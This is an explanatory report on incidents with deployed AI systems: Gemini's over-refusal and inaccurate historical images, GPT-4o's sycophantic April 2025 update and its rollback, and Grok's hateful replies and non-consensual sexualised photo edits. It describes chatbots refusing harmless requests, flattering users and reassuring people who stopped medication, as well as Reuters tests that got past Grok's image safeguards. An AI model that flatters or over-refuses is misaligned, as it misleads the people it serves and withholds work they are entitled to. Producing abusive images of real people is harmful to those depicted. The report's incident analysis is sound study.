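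The Indian tests might have involved a different and weaker system. Microsoft told The Verge that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. But the complaints date from late 2022, and Warren's sources said that early versions had far less personality until then. They said OpenAI had shared its next-generation model with Microsoft that summer.

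Later reporting strengthens the link. A New Yorker investigation, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, on Bing users in India in 2022. Microsoft did so without clearance from the safety board the two companies had set up to review releases, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft first denied that GPT-4 was involved, then confirmed it. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* treats the story as confirmation of an anecdote people had already been telling. This doesn't prove that Gupta was talking to GPT-4, but it makes her complaint harder to dismiss as being about an obsolete chatbot.

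The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft early that year that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. If that warning reached executives who could have delayed the launch, they had some time before February to decide whether to do so. They would have known that replies roughly like those in Gupta's exchange were likely, though not about the exchange itself. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, however, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had worked together to study the potential harms before release.

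Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Allyn that Microsoft should have kept the chatbot in the lab a little longer. Mehdi said the company did not regret releasing it, because lab tests can find only some problems. Both could be right about testing. The Indian trial, which tested the chatbot on real customers, seems to have found the fault, but Microsoft had no reliable way of getting the result to the people preparing the launch.

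### Gemini's images of people

Google's chatbot, by contrast, produced embarrassing images partly because the company had tried to prevent a known fault. Google added the image generator, which used a model named Imagen 2, around the start of February 2024, when the chatbot was still called Bard. It renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

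Users who asked Gemini for pictures of people from history got historically inaccurate images. Gizmodo (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and says Gemini apparently refused to show white people. The images went viral in the week of 19 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Google issued two short statements that week, and on 22 February it stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* confirms that date.

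The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of Google Search, published a longer explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He named two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious over time than the company intended, and it refused some harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

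The first fault came from a reasonable attempt to vary the people in generated images. A request for football players or someone walking a dog doesn't specify what the people look like, and without such tuning an image model may keep drawing the kind of person who appeared most often in its training pictures. Raghavan argued that Google's users, who live all over the world, would probably want some variety. But a request for a Viking or a Nazi soldier implies a good deal about appearance because of the historical context, even if it doesn't name an ethnicity. The tuning led the model to vary the people in those images too, because the prompts didn't specify ethnicity.

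The second fault made the first harder to work around, because a user who left ethnicity out of a historical request and got an inaccurate picture might be refused after adding it. Raghavan used "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request for which users should get exactly what they ask for.

Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked. Developers can train the image model itself to vary people's appearance, or they can have a language model add details to the user's request before it reaches the image model. In the second case, the image model may be following its prompt accurately, and replacing it would then change very little. The difference matters for judging what Google later fixed.

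The detection time is hard to state exactly. The generator had been available for about three weeks when Google paused it, and the variety fault may have been present from the start. Raghavan's remark that the model had become more cautious over time suggests that the refusals started later or got worse. Google decided on the pause within a few days of the pictures spreading, and it seems to have taken effect almost immediately.

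### The return with a new model

Gemini continued to answer questions during the pause and could still draw dragons, landscapes and other subjects without people. Raghavan stressed that the app was separate from Google Search and the company's other products, which the pause did not affect. He promised extensive tests before Gemini could draw people again but would not rule out further offensive or inaccurate pictures.

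Gemini regained the ability to generate images of people just over six months later. In late August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that all users would get a new image model, Imagen 3, over the coming days. At first, only subscribers to the paid Advanced, Business and Enterprise versions would be able to generate images of people, and only in English. Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* and TechCentral.ie's *Google updates AI image generation tools after ‘inaccuracy’ incident* (2024) reported this restriction. Google said it hoped to reach more users and languages soon but gave no date for free users.

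Starting with subscribers meant that fewer people would be using the feature, so there would be fewer embarrassing pictures if the fix failed. It also turned a feature that had once been free into a reason to subscribe. Google did not say which consideration mattered more. It also barred the new version from drawing photorealistic, identifiable individuals, children, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. These bans address real risks, some of which xAI later faced when it tried to limit image editing by its chatbot Grok, but they have little to do with the inaccurate pictures of Vikings that led to the pause.

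### Causes and conditions

Microsoft's cap prevented the long conversations in which the fault had appeared, but it didn't change the model's weights. The tendencies that had produced Sydney remained after 17 February, and a user who provoked the chatbot in the first five turns could in principle still get a nasty reply. This was a sensible compromise for an unpleasant but mostly harmless fault, because people with ordinary questions barely noticed the cap and Microsoft gained time to work on the model.

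Microsoft used at least some of the time under the turn limits to change the chatbot. In early March, it gave users a choice between more creative and more precise answers, and Parakhin said that the options involved differently trained models as well as different system prompts. Raising the limit gradually let Microsoft test slightly longer conversations and return to the previous limit if the problems came back. The limit later reached 20 turns, above the 15 at which problems had tended to start. This suggests that Microsoft had fixed part of the cause, but outsiders cannot separate the effect of new training from the effect of refusing to discuss feelings. The refusals also had a drawback. A year after his conversation with Bing Chat, Roose wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that the most common complaint he heard about chatbots was that they were too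 boring.

Google could not have used a similar cap. Chat length is easy to measure, but blocking only the requests that would go wrong would have required Gemini to recognise when a picture called for historical accuracy, which it had failed to do. Google therefore had to remove accurate pictures too, including the Black teacher in a classroom that Raghavan gave as an example of a perfectly good request. Its restriction was broader than Microsoft's and, within the Gemini app, more complete. It was also less costly commercially, because Gemini was still a useful chatbot without pictures of people, whereas Bing Chat would have had little to offer without conversation.

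A complete pause cannot show whether the cause has been fixed, because a function that nobody can use will not show any faults, so the evidence has to come from the repair. After six months of work, Google claimed "significant progress" on images of people and reported technical improvements, better sets of test requests and exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the system fail. These claims are plausible, but the faults that Raghavan had named lay in how Google had tuned the feature and in its excessive caution, and a sharper image model does not automatically correct either. Google did not report in the announcement how often the new version drew historical figures accurately or refused harmless requests.

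## Returning to an earlier version: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version praised almost anything users told it. OpenAI changed the system prompt and then restored the previous version, finishing about five days after the release began. These changes ended the worst of the flattery, but the restored version probably had a milder form of the same fault.

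Researchers call the fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model may agree with a false statement or assure someone who has behaved badly that they did the right thing.

### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI described its procedure for updating the model in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two accounts. The company had made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, it starts with a base model and trains it to imitate a large set of ideal answers written by people or by existing models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes its own answers to prompts, OpenAI scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

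The score combines several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts, and this balance shapes the finished model.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user's earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

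An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.4, while the signal from user ratings scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If *w* is the share of the total that depends on user ratings, then:

total score = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × ratings score

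| Share that depends on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 15% | 0.725 | 0.475 |
| 45% | 0.575 | 0.625 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the share passes 40%. If three changes each add 15 percentage points, the honest answer will score higher when engineers test each change alone, but the model will learn to flatter when they combine all three. OpenAI has not published the actual weights, and the memory and data changes probably worked less directly.

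Thumbs ratings are especially likely to reward flattery because the person who asked the question also grades the answer. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results from this arrangement. OpenAI was more cautious, calling its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery went away.

### What the model told people

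One Reddit user posted GPT-4o's response to a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick. The model called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, VentureBeat (2025) reported. In a longer extract that Willison (2025) published, it also praised the user's grasp of production, safety and marketing. When someone asked about the Beatles and Wings, the model replied that "your questions really are that incredible", according to CTV News.

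More worryingly, the model reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. When one user pretended to have paranoid delusions, it praised their clarity and self-trust. Screenshots like these can't show how often such replies occurred, and some came from people trying to provoke them. But OpenAI confirmed the general pattern and said the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

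### Why the checks before launch missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to a model, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, although they also included questions about suicide and health. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made their work part of the launch process.

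General tests can easily miss this kind of fault. In a Nature study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a friendlier style with the same content, and fine-tuned the models on the rewrites. They then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

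The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. When the user's message stated a mistaken belief, the gap was 11 points. But the warm models refused harmful requests at rates similar to the originals. They also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which scored lower on the knowledge test, so a developer relying on those tests would have noticed little wrong.

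Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained three of the models on a cold, concise style to check whether fine-tuning in general was to blame. These models mostly stayed as accurate as the originals or improved. Unlike OpenAI, the researchers used only supervised fine-tuning and no user ratings, but their study still helps explain OpenAI's good offline results.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in Science, helps explain why this was poor evidence. It reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one of them, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. Half used a version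 instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified, and the others used one instructed to treat it as unjustified.

People who talked to the agreeable version rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The higher ratings and return visits would have counted as successes in A/B tests like OpenAI's, which would not have measured the other two effects. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, so these figures show the difference between approval and disapproval, which is larger than the effect of adding some flattery to an ordinary answer.

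Before the launch, some of the experienced OpenAI employees who talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks" reported that the update felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem. The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation gives a less flattering account. Users returned more often to the version that won the A/B test, known internally as "HH". The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it to improve engagement.

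These accounts conflict on how clearly testers warned OpenAI, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to the user data than to the warning. OpenAI has since called that the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. Staff monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong.

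Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt. Willison compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The old one contained instructions to adapt to the user's tone and try to match their "vibe". In the new one, the model was instructed to be honest and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, at first blamed the original system prompt and called the new one an antidote. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about matching the user's vibe was not the cause, according to an update to Willison's post. The flattery came mainly from the new weights, so the prompt could reduce it but not remove it. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said that system prompts were too blunt a tool to reliably make a model disagree gracefully. Ibrahim and colleagues found that prompts were also limited in adding warmth, with weaker and less consistent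 effects than training.

OpenAI started the rollback on Monday 28 April, and it took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first. On Tuesday, chief executive Sam Altman said the company was still restoring it for paying customers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

Detection therefore took up to three days, the decision less than a day, and execution about a day. This assumes OpenAI learned of the problem only after launch. If the testers' warning counts as knowledge, detection time was zero, and nearly all of the delay before the rollback was decision time.

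The sycophancy might have gone undetected for far longer if GPT-4o had flattered people more skilfully. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies catastrophic risks from AI, wrote that people were discussing sycophancy only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". Praise for excrement on a stick is easy to ridicule, but users may never report a model whose praise they find believable. Their ratings would then encourage its developer to keep it.

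### Why the rollback took a day

OpenAI could restore the earlier version only because it had kept that version's weights. Training changes a great many weights at once, and engineers can't find the ones responsible for flattery and delete them. Training a corrected model instead would have taken longer and produced another version with unknown faults. The old version had already been in public use for weeks or months.

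The rollback was slower than the prompt change because every group of chips that runs the model must load its own copy of the weights, while changing the system prompt in one place can affect everyone almost immediately. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and serving that many people requires a very large number of machines.

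If a company reloads all of those machines at once, nobody can use the service until they finish. It can instead switch a few at a time while the rest keep running, and check for errors before it continues. At 5% of the machines per hour, the switch would take 20 hours. OpenAI did not publish its schedule. It said only that it took a day over the rollback to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

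Some users therefore kept getting the faulty model for up to another day, though with the improved prompt. Because the fault was excessive praise, it was reasonable to accept this delay to keep ChatGPT online. If the model had posed an immediate danger, OpenAI could have shut the service down first and restored the old version afterwards, though that would have cut off hundreds of millions of people.

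The rollback also left users' old conversations in place. As with Bing Chat, earlier messages could shape later replies, so if someone continued a conversation from that weekend, the flattery in it could have influenced the restored model. ChatGPT's memory might also have carried some of that flattery into new chats, and OpenAI said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Whether the earlier version still flattered users

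OpenAI said only that it had returned to the previous version of GPT-4o. The Decoder identifies it as the one from March 2025.

Signs of trouble had appeared by late March, when a user complained that ChatGPT had gone from neutral and informative to talking "like a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids", CTV News reported. Altman and other OpenAI leaders were also receiving strange emails from people who described incredible conversations with the chatbot. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) counts these emails among the first signs that the chatbot was destabilising some of its users. Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", according to Live Science. If the March version was one of those, OpenAI had returned to a model that he considered part of the problem.

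Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models for the Science study and recorded how often each one explicitly endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. An earlier version of their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), lists the models. The four proprietary models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. The seven open-weight models were three of Meta's Llama models, two from Mistral, and one each from DeepSeek and Qwen. The GPT-4o they tested was the November 2024 version.

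They used three collections of text, with these average results across the models:

| Material | Number of items | Endorsement by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 48 points above the human rate of 39% |
| Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest actions | 6,560 | 47% |

The paper gives the first result as "48% higher" but describes the figure as a difference from the human rate, so it appears to be in percentage points.

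The advice result is the most useful of the three because it compares the models directly with people. Its weakness is that Cheng and colleagues left out answers that were neutral or endorsed the user only implicitly, leaving 885 of the 3,027 requests for a typical model. They report that models still endorsed users far more than people did under other ways of counting the answers. The Reddit result is harder to interpret because the models had to say whether the writer was in the wrong, and a model that guessed at random would side with the writer about half the time. Even so, 51% is a poor score for a source of advice, since the readers had judged against every one of these writers.

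Ibrahim and colleagues also found some sycophancy in models before training them to be warmer. These original models, which included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and models from other companies, made more mistakes when a user suggested a wrong answer. GPT-4o therefore showed ordinary sycophancy months before the April update.

Neither study tested the April version, so they can't show how much of the flattery OpenAI removed. The rollback clearly got rid of the exaggerated praise people had ridiculed, but it could only return the model to its earlier level of sycophancy, which the measurements suggest was still quite high by human standards. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted there was an easy fix and thought developers would need to make larger changes to how they train models. Commercial incentives work against such changes, because people in the Science experiments trusted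 the sycophantic versions more. Jang said some users had liked the April version's outgoing, emoji-filled style, and many people objected when OpenAI later retired GPT-4o.

Milder sycophancy can still be dangerous when someone asks for medical advice. In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, sued OpenAI over her death that February. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her epilepsy medication and hide this from her doctors, according to Business Standard. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. The allegations remain unproven, and neither study can show that sycophancy caused her death. But the allegations closely resemble reports from April 2025 that GPT-4o reassured people who had stopped taking their medication.

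## Repeated partial fixes: Grok in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery by restoring an older model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to intervene in its chatbot Grok at least three times between May 2025 and January 2026. Each time, it changed some of Grok's instructions or limited a function, and kept the rest of the service running. After the third intervention, reporters could still get Grok to make sexualised pictures of people who had not agreed to them.

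Anyone on X, Musk's social network, can tag the Grok account in a post and get a public reply. Users can also chat with Grok privately, either inside X or in a separate app and website. A fix to the public account may therefore leave the private chatbot unchanged.

### The promises of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, the Grok account began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The term refers to the false claim that there is an organised campaign to kill the country's white people. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the account's system prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process.

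xAI promised three safeguards. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that no employee could change them without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. These measures suited the fault, since one unreviewed change had altered the account's behaviour for everyone. But publication and review covered only the prompt, and the next failure came from another part of the software.

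### Sixteen hours in July 2025

At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that prepares the Grok account's input. The update restored instructions that the company had stopped using. By the next day the account was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts. It sometimes brought up the Nazis unprompted.

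xAI said that its staff saw the replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate immediately. The faulty update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the account's replies, so the stop came at around 3 PM. Microsoft had needed about as long to suspend Tay. If "morning" means some time between 6 AM and noon, detection took 7 to 13 hours, and the decision and its execution took the remaining 3 to 9. The night in California was a working day in Europe, and a monitoring team that really worked around the clock should have seen the posts well before the morning.

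The stop applied only to the account's text posts. The account could still make images, and the private chatbot stayed online. xAI began deleting the antisemitic posts, and on 9 July it launched a new model, Grok 4, while the account's replies were still off. The company published its apology late on Friday 11 July, and the account was replying again by then or soon afterwards.

On 9 July, a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok content after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in replies to users. The order appears to have covered about 50 posts, so people in Turkey could still use Grok.

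Deleting the posts did not remove "MechaHitler" from the web, because the name had already spread. Within days, users found that Grok 4 sometimes answered "Hitler" when they asked for its surname. xAI explained that the model had no surname, so it searched the internet for one and found the jokes about the earlier incident. The company changed the prompt again. A chatbot that can search the web may repeat its old failures after finding them in news reports and screenshots, even if its developer has deleted all the original posts.

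### Old instructions or a faulty model

xAI found the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see which of them matters. Engadget reproduces the three instructions that the company identified. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second required it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third asked it to answer like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

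The second instruction probably caused much of the hateful output. When a user tags the Grok account, the software gives the model the thread so far, so an instruction to match the thread's tone leads the model to imitate extremist posts if the thread contains them. xAI said that the model prioritized earlier posts, "including any unsavory posts", when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Each hateful reply then became part of the thread, as Bing Chat's odd answers had become part of its long conversations.

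In this account, the fault lay in the added text. xAI stressed that the update was independent of the underlying language model. It removed the old code and said it had restructured the whole system. Musk at first said something similar. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put some of the responsibility on the people who had provoked it. A few days later he wrote instead that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt and had failed because too much rubbish was coming in at the level of the underlying model. He added that xAI would choose the training data for its next model more carefully.

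These explanations can both be true. Ablation can show that the replies stop when a certain line is removed, but not why the model reacted to that line by praising Hitler. People can be blunt and match the tone of a conversation without doing that. Musk's first remark explains the least because it does not cover the replies that nobody had asked for. If his second is right, xAI's fix resembled Microsoft's limit on conversation length, which removed the trigger but left the tendency in the model's weights.

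The episode also exposed a gap in xAI's May promises. Outsiders could read the system prompt on GitHub, but xAI's explanation implies that the harmful lines reached the model by another route. Publishing a prompt helps outsiders only if it contains all the text the model receives.

### Editing photographs of real people

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users soon found that they could also use Grok to undress other people in photographs, including children, and the images appeared publicly on X.

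*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok usually refused to make fully nude images but would alter photographs to put people in revealing clothes. Many of those people had not consented. In one case, Dupré (2026) writes in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, abusers made illegal sexual images from a girl's school yearbook and homecoming photographs. Three teenagers in Tennessee are now suing over the case.

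The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted on X comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. It counted about 4.6 million Grok images posted in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January and drew a sample of 20,000. With the help of AI software, it judged 12,995 of these (65%) to be sexualised. It scaled this share up to an estimate of 3,002,712 images, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation. Another 101 images in the sample were sexualised and probably showed children, which gives an estimate of 23,338 such images in total.

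The size of the sample is not the main weakness. If CCDH drew it at random, chance alone would move the 3 million figure by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less certain because it depends on just 101 images, and chance could put it anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Other limits matter more:

- Software did much of the sorting, and software can misjudge both the content of a picture and a person's age.
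- The definition was broad. A realistic picture of someone in underwear or swimwear counted as sexualised, so Musk's own bikini picture would have qualified.
- CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the prompts and did not determine whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes.

The estimate therefore counts sexualised images, and it is unknown how many people users undressed in images against their will. CCDH is also a longtime opponent of Musk. X sued the group in 2023 over earlier research, and a judge dismissed the case.

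Two other counts make it unlikely that CCDH invented or greatly exaggerated the problem. The New York Times made its own, deliberately cautious estimate. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a count by the research group AI Forensics, which covered the days around the new feature's release.

| Count | Period | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
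| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 of 4.6 million images | 65% sexualised, about 3 million |
| New York Times | Nine days | About 4.4 million posts | At least 41% probably sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images from a study of 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" |

The New York Times (2026) counted only images of women, which partly explains why its figure was lower than CCDH's. It found that even this figure exceeded the totals for whole collections of sexualised deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, usually of real people) on other websites.

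### From the first complaints to the first limit

X easily detected this fault because its own platform displayed the images. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted the company on 5 January and asked for an explanation by 9 January. NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'* reports that a European Commission spokesman called the images illegal and appalling the same day, and that xAI had said it was working on the problem. X first limited the feature on the night of 8 to 9 January.

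The company therefore knew of the problem for at least three days before it first imposed a restriction. At the average rate CCDH estimated, about 273,000 sexualised images a day, Grok would have posted about 800,000 more in that time. An analysis reported by Bloomberg found up to 6,700 an hour over one 24-hour period, which would give a little under half a million over three days.

X could have acted sooner by turning off photo editing before it found the cause, just as Google had stopped Gemini from drawing any people while it looked for a better solution. Dupré writes that Musk first responded by laughing at some of the pictures, and he praised the growth in X's user numbers during the same period. This suggests that most of the delay was a choice, although nobody outside the company knows what its engineers were doing in those days.

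Staffing may also have contributed. Grok's safety team, which was supposed to prevent major harms, reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. The team may not be the monitoring group that xAI had promised in May, but so few people could have checked only a tiny share of Grok's output.

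### Payment first, then blocks

The first restriction limited the image tools to paying users. This cut the number of people who could use them, and paying users leave billing details that may help the police. But Grok would still make the same kinds of images for anyone who subscribed, and the company now earned money from their subscriptions.

X added a second set of restrictions on 14 January. It stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide, including subscribers. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that X blocked the generation of new images of this kind only in places where the law forbids them. Users could get around the new limits by going to a place without such a law, appearing to be in one, or using Grok outside X.

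Later changes dealt with the separate Grok service, at least in Britain:

| Date (2026) | Where | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 January | Image tools on X | Only paying users can generate or edit images |
| 14 January | Grok account on X, worldwide | No editing of real people into revealing clothing |
| 14 January | X, where the law forbids such images | No generating of real people in revealing clothing |
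| Around January | Separate Grok service | Ofcom reports a block on making or viewing images of real people in revealing attire |
| By October | Separate Grok service, UK addresses only | No pornographic images, and no sexually explicit talk from companion chatbots such as "Ani" |

None of this removed the pictures that already existed. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample, about 29 of 101, were still on X in mid-January. These images are the one category that is illegal almost everywhere and that a platform has the strongest reasons to delete.

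### Three countries block Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, when X had only restricted the image tools to subscribers. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines in the middle of the month. The governments made internet providers stop connecting their customers to Grok. Users could still get around the blocks with a VPN, which makes a connection seem to come from another country, and the Grok account on X kept answering some people in Malaysia after the block began.

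All three governments restored access within about three weeks, in return for promises. Malaysia ended its block on 23 January, after X told the regulator about additional safeguards, and said it would keep monitoring the service. The Philippines lifted its block at about the same time, after the developer promised to remove the image-manipulation tools that had raised concerns about children. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after its communications ministry accepted a letter from X setting out the measures taken. The ministry said the restoration was conditional and reserved the right to block Grok again.

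The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks probably had some effect on X, since they came just before the second set of restrictions, whereas the Philippines acted only afterwards. But British and EU regulators were pressing the company at the same time, so we can't separate the effect of the blocks from theirs. The governments' decisions to lift the blocks are easier to question, because they accepted X's description of its safeguards while journalists were finding that Grok would still do much of what had caused the outrage.

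### What Reuters found after the curbs

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, tested the new limits with photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed. They asked Grok to show the people pictured in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. In many requests, they falsely said that the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* has the full report.

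| Dates (January 2026) | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. A developer can't always tell from a photograph whether its owner agreed to an edit, but here the reporters' messages made the answer clear. Reuters put the same or almost the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time, so the industry was clearly able to build the safeguards that Grok lacked.

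The first round began on the day of X's announcement, so some of its prompts may have reached Grok before the changes took full effect. The second round, two weeks later, is the better test of those changes, and Grok still complied two-thirds of the time. Reuters could not say whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. With so few prompts, a gap of this size would occur about one time in ten even if nothing had changed.

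The public Grok account had improved much more than the private chatbot. Reuters found that the account no longer produced sexualised pictures in the same volume. This mattered because a public reply shows a humiliating image to the victim's friends and to strangers, while an image made in a private chat reaches them only if the user posts it. But a user who wants to harm someone can easily do that, so the restriction removed the most visible harm without removing the ability to cause it. Similarly, Galactica's weights had remained available after its demo closed.

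The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results don't show how Grok would have handled the most serious requests. They also don't show what users in Malaysia or Indonesia would have seen. xAI sent Reuters its standard reply to the press, "Legacy Media Lies", and did not answer its detailed questions.

In June, Wired found that Grok's website still hosted dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and one American politician, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

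### Investigations in Britain and the EU

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful online content. Three days later it called the new restrictions "a welcome development" but kept the case open. In February and March its researchers used their own accounts to test X and the Grok account, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026).

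The law covers services on which users share material with each other, so Ofcom could investigate the Grok account on X but not the making of illegal images in the separate Grok app. xAI restricted that app as a result of talks with Ofcom, not an order. Ofcom says in its 14 October update that xAI had blocked images of real people in revealing clothing in the app around the time the investigation opened. That is hard to reconcile with Reuters' results from late January, unless the block came later than Ofcom suggests or often failed.

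The October update also narrowed the case. Ofcom had found that some pornography on X remained visible to accounts without a completed age check. After X corrected this, Ofcom set aside its questions about protecting children from pornography to concentrate on illegal content and complaints. It had still not decided whether X had broken the law. According to Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court could order internet providers to block the site.

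In January, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms. One question is whether X should have sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026). That question could matter more than any later fine, because a proper assessment might have caught the fault before it put anyone's photograph at risk.

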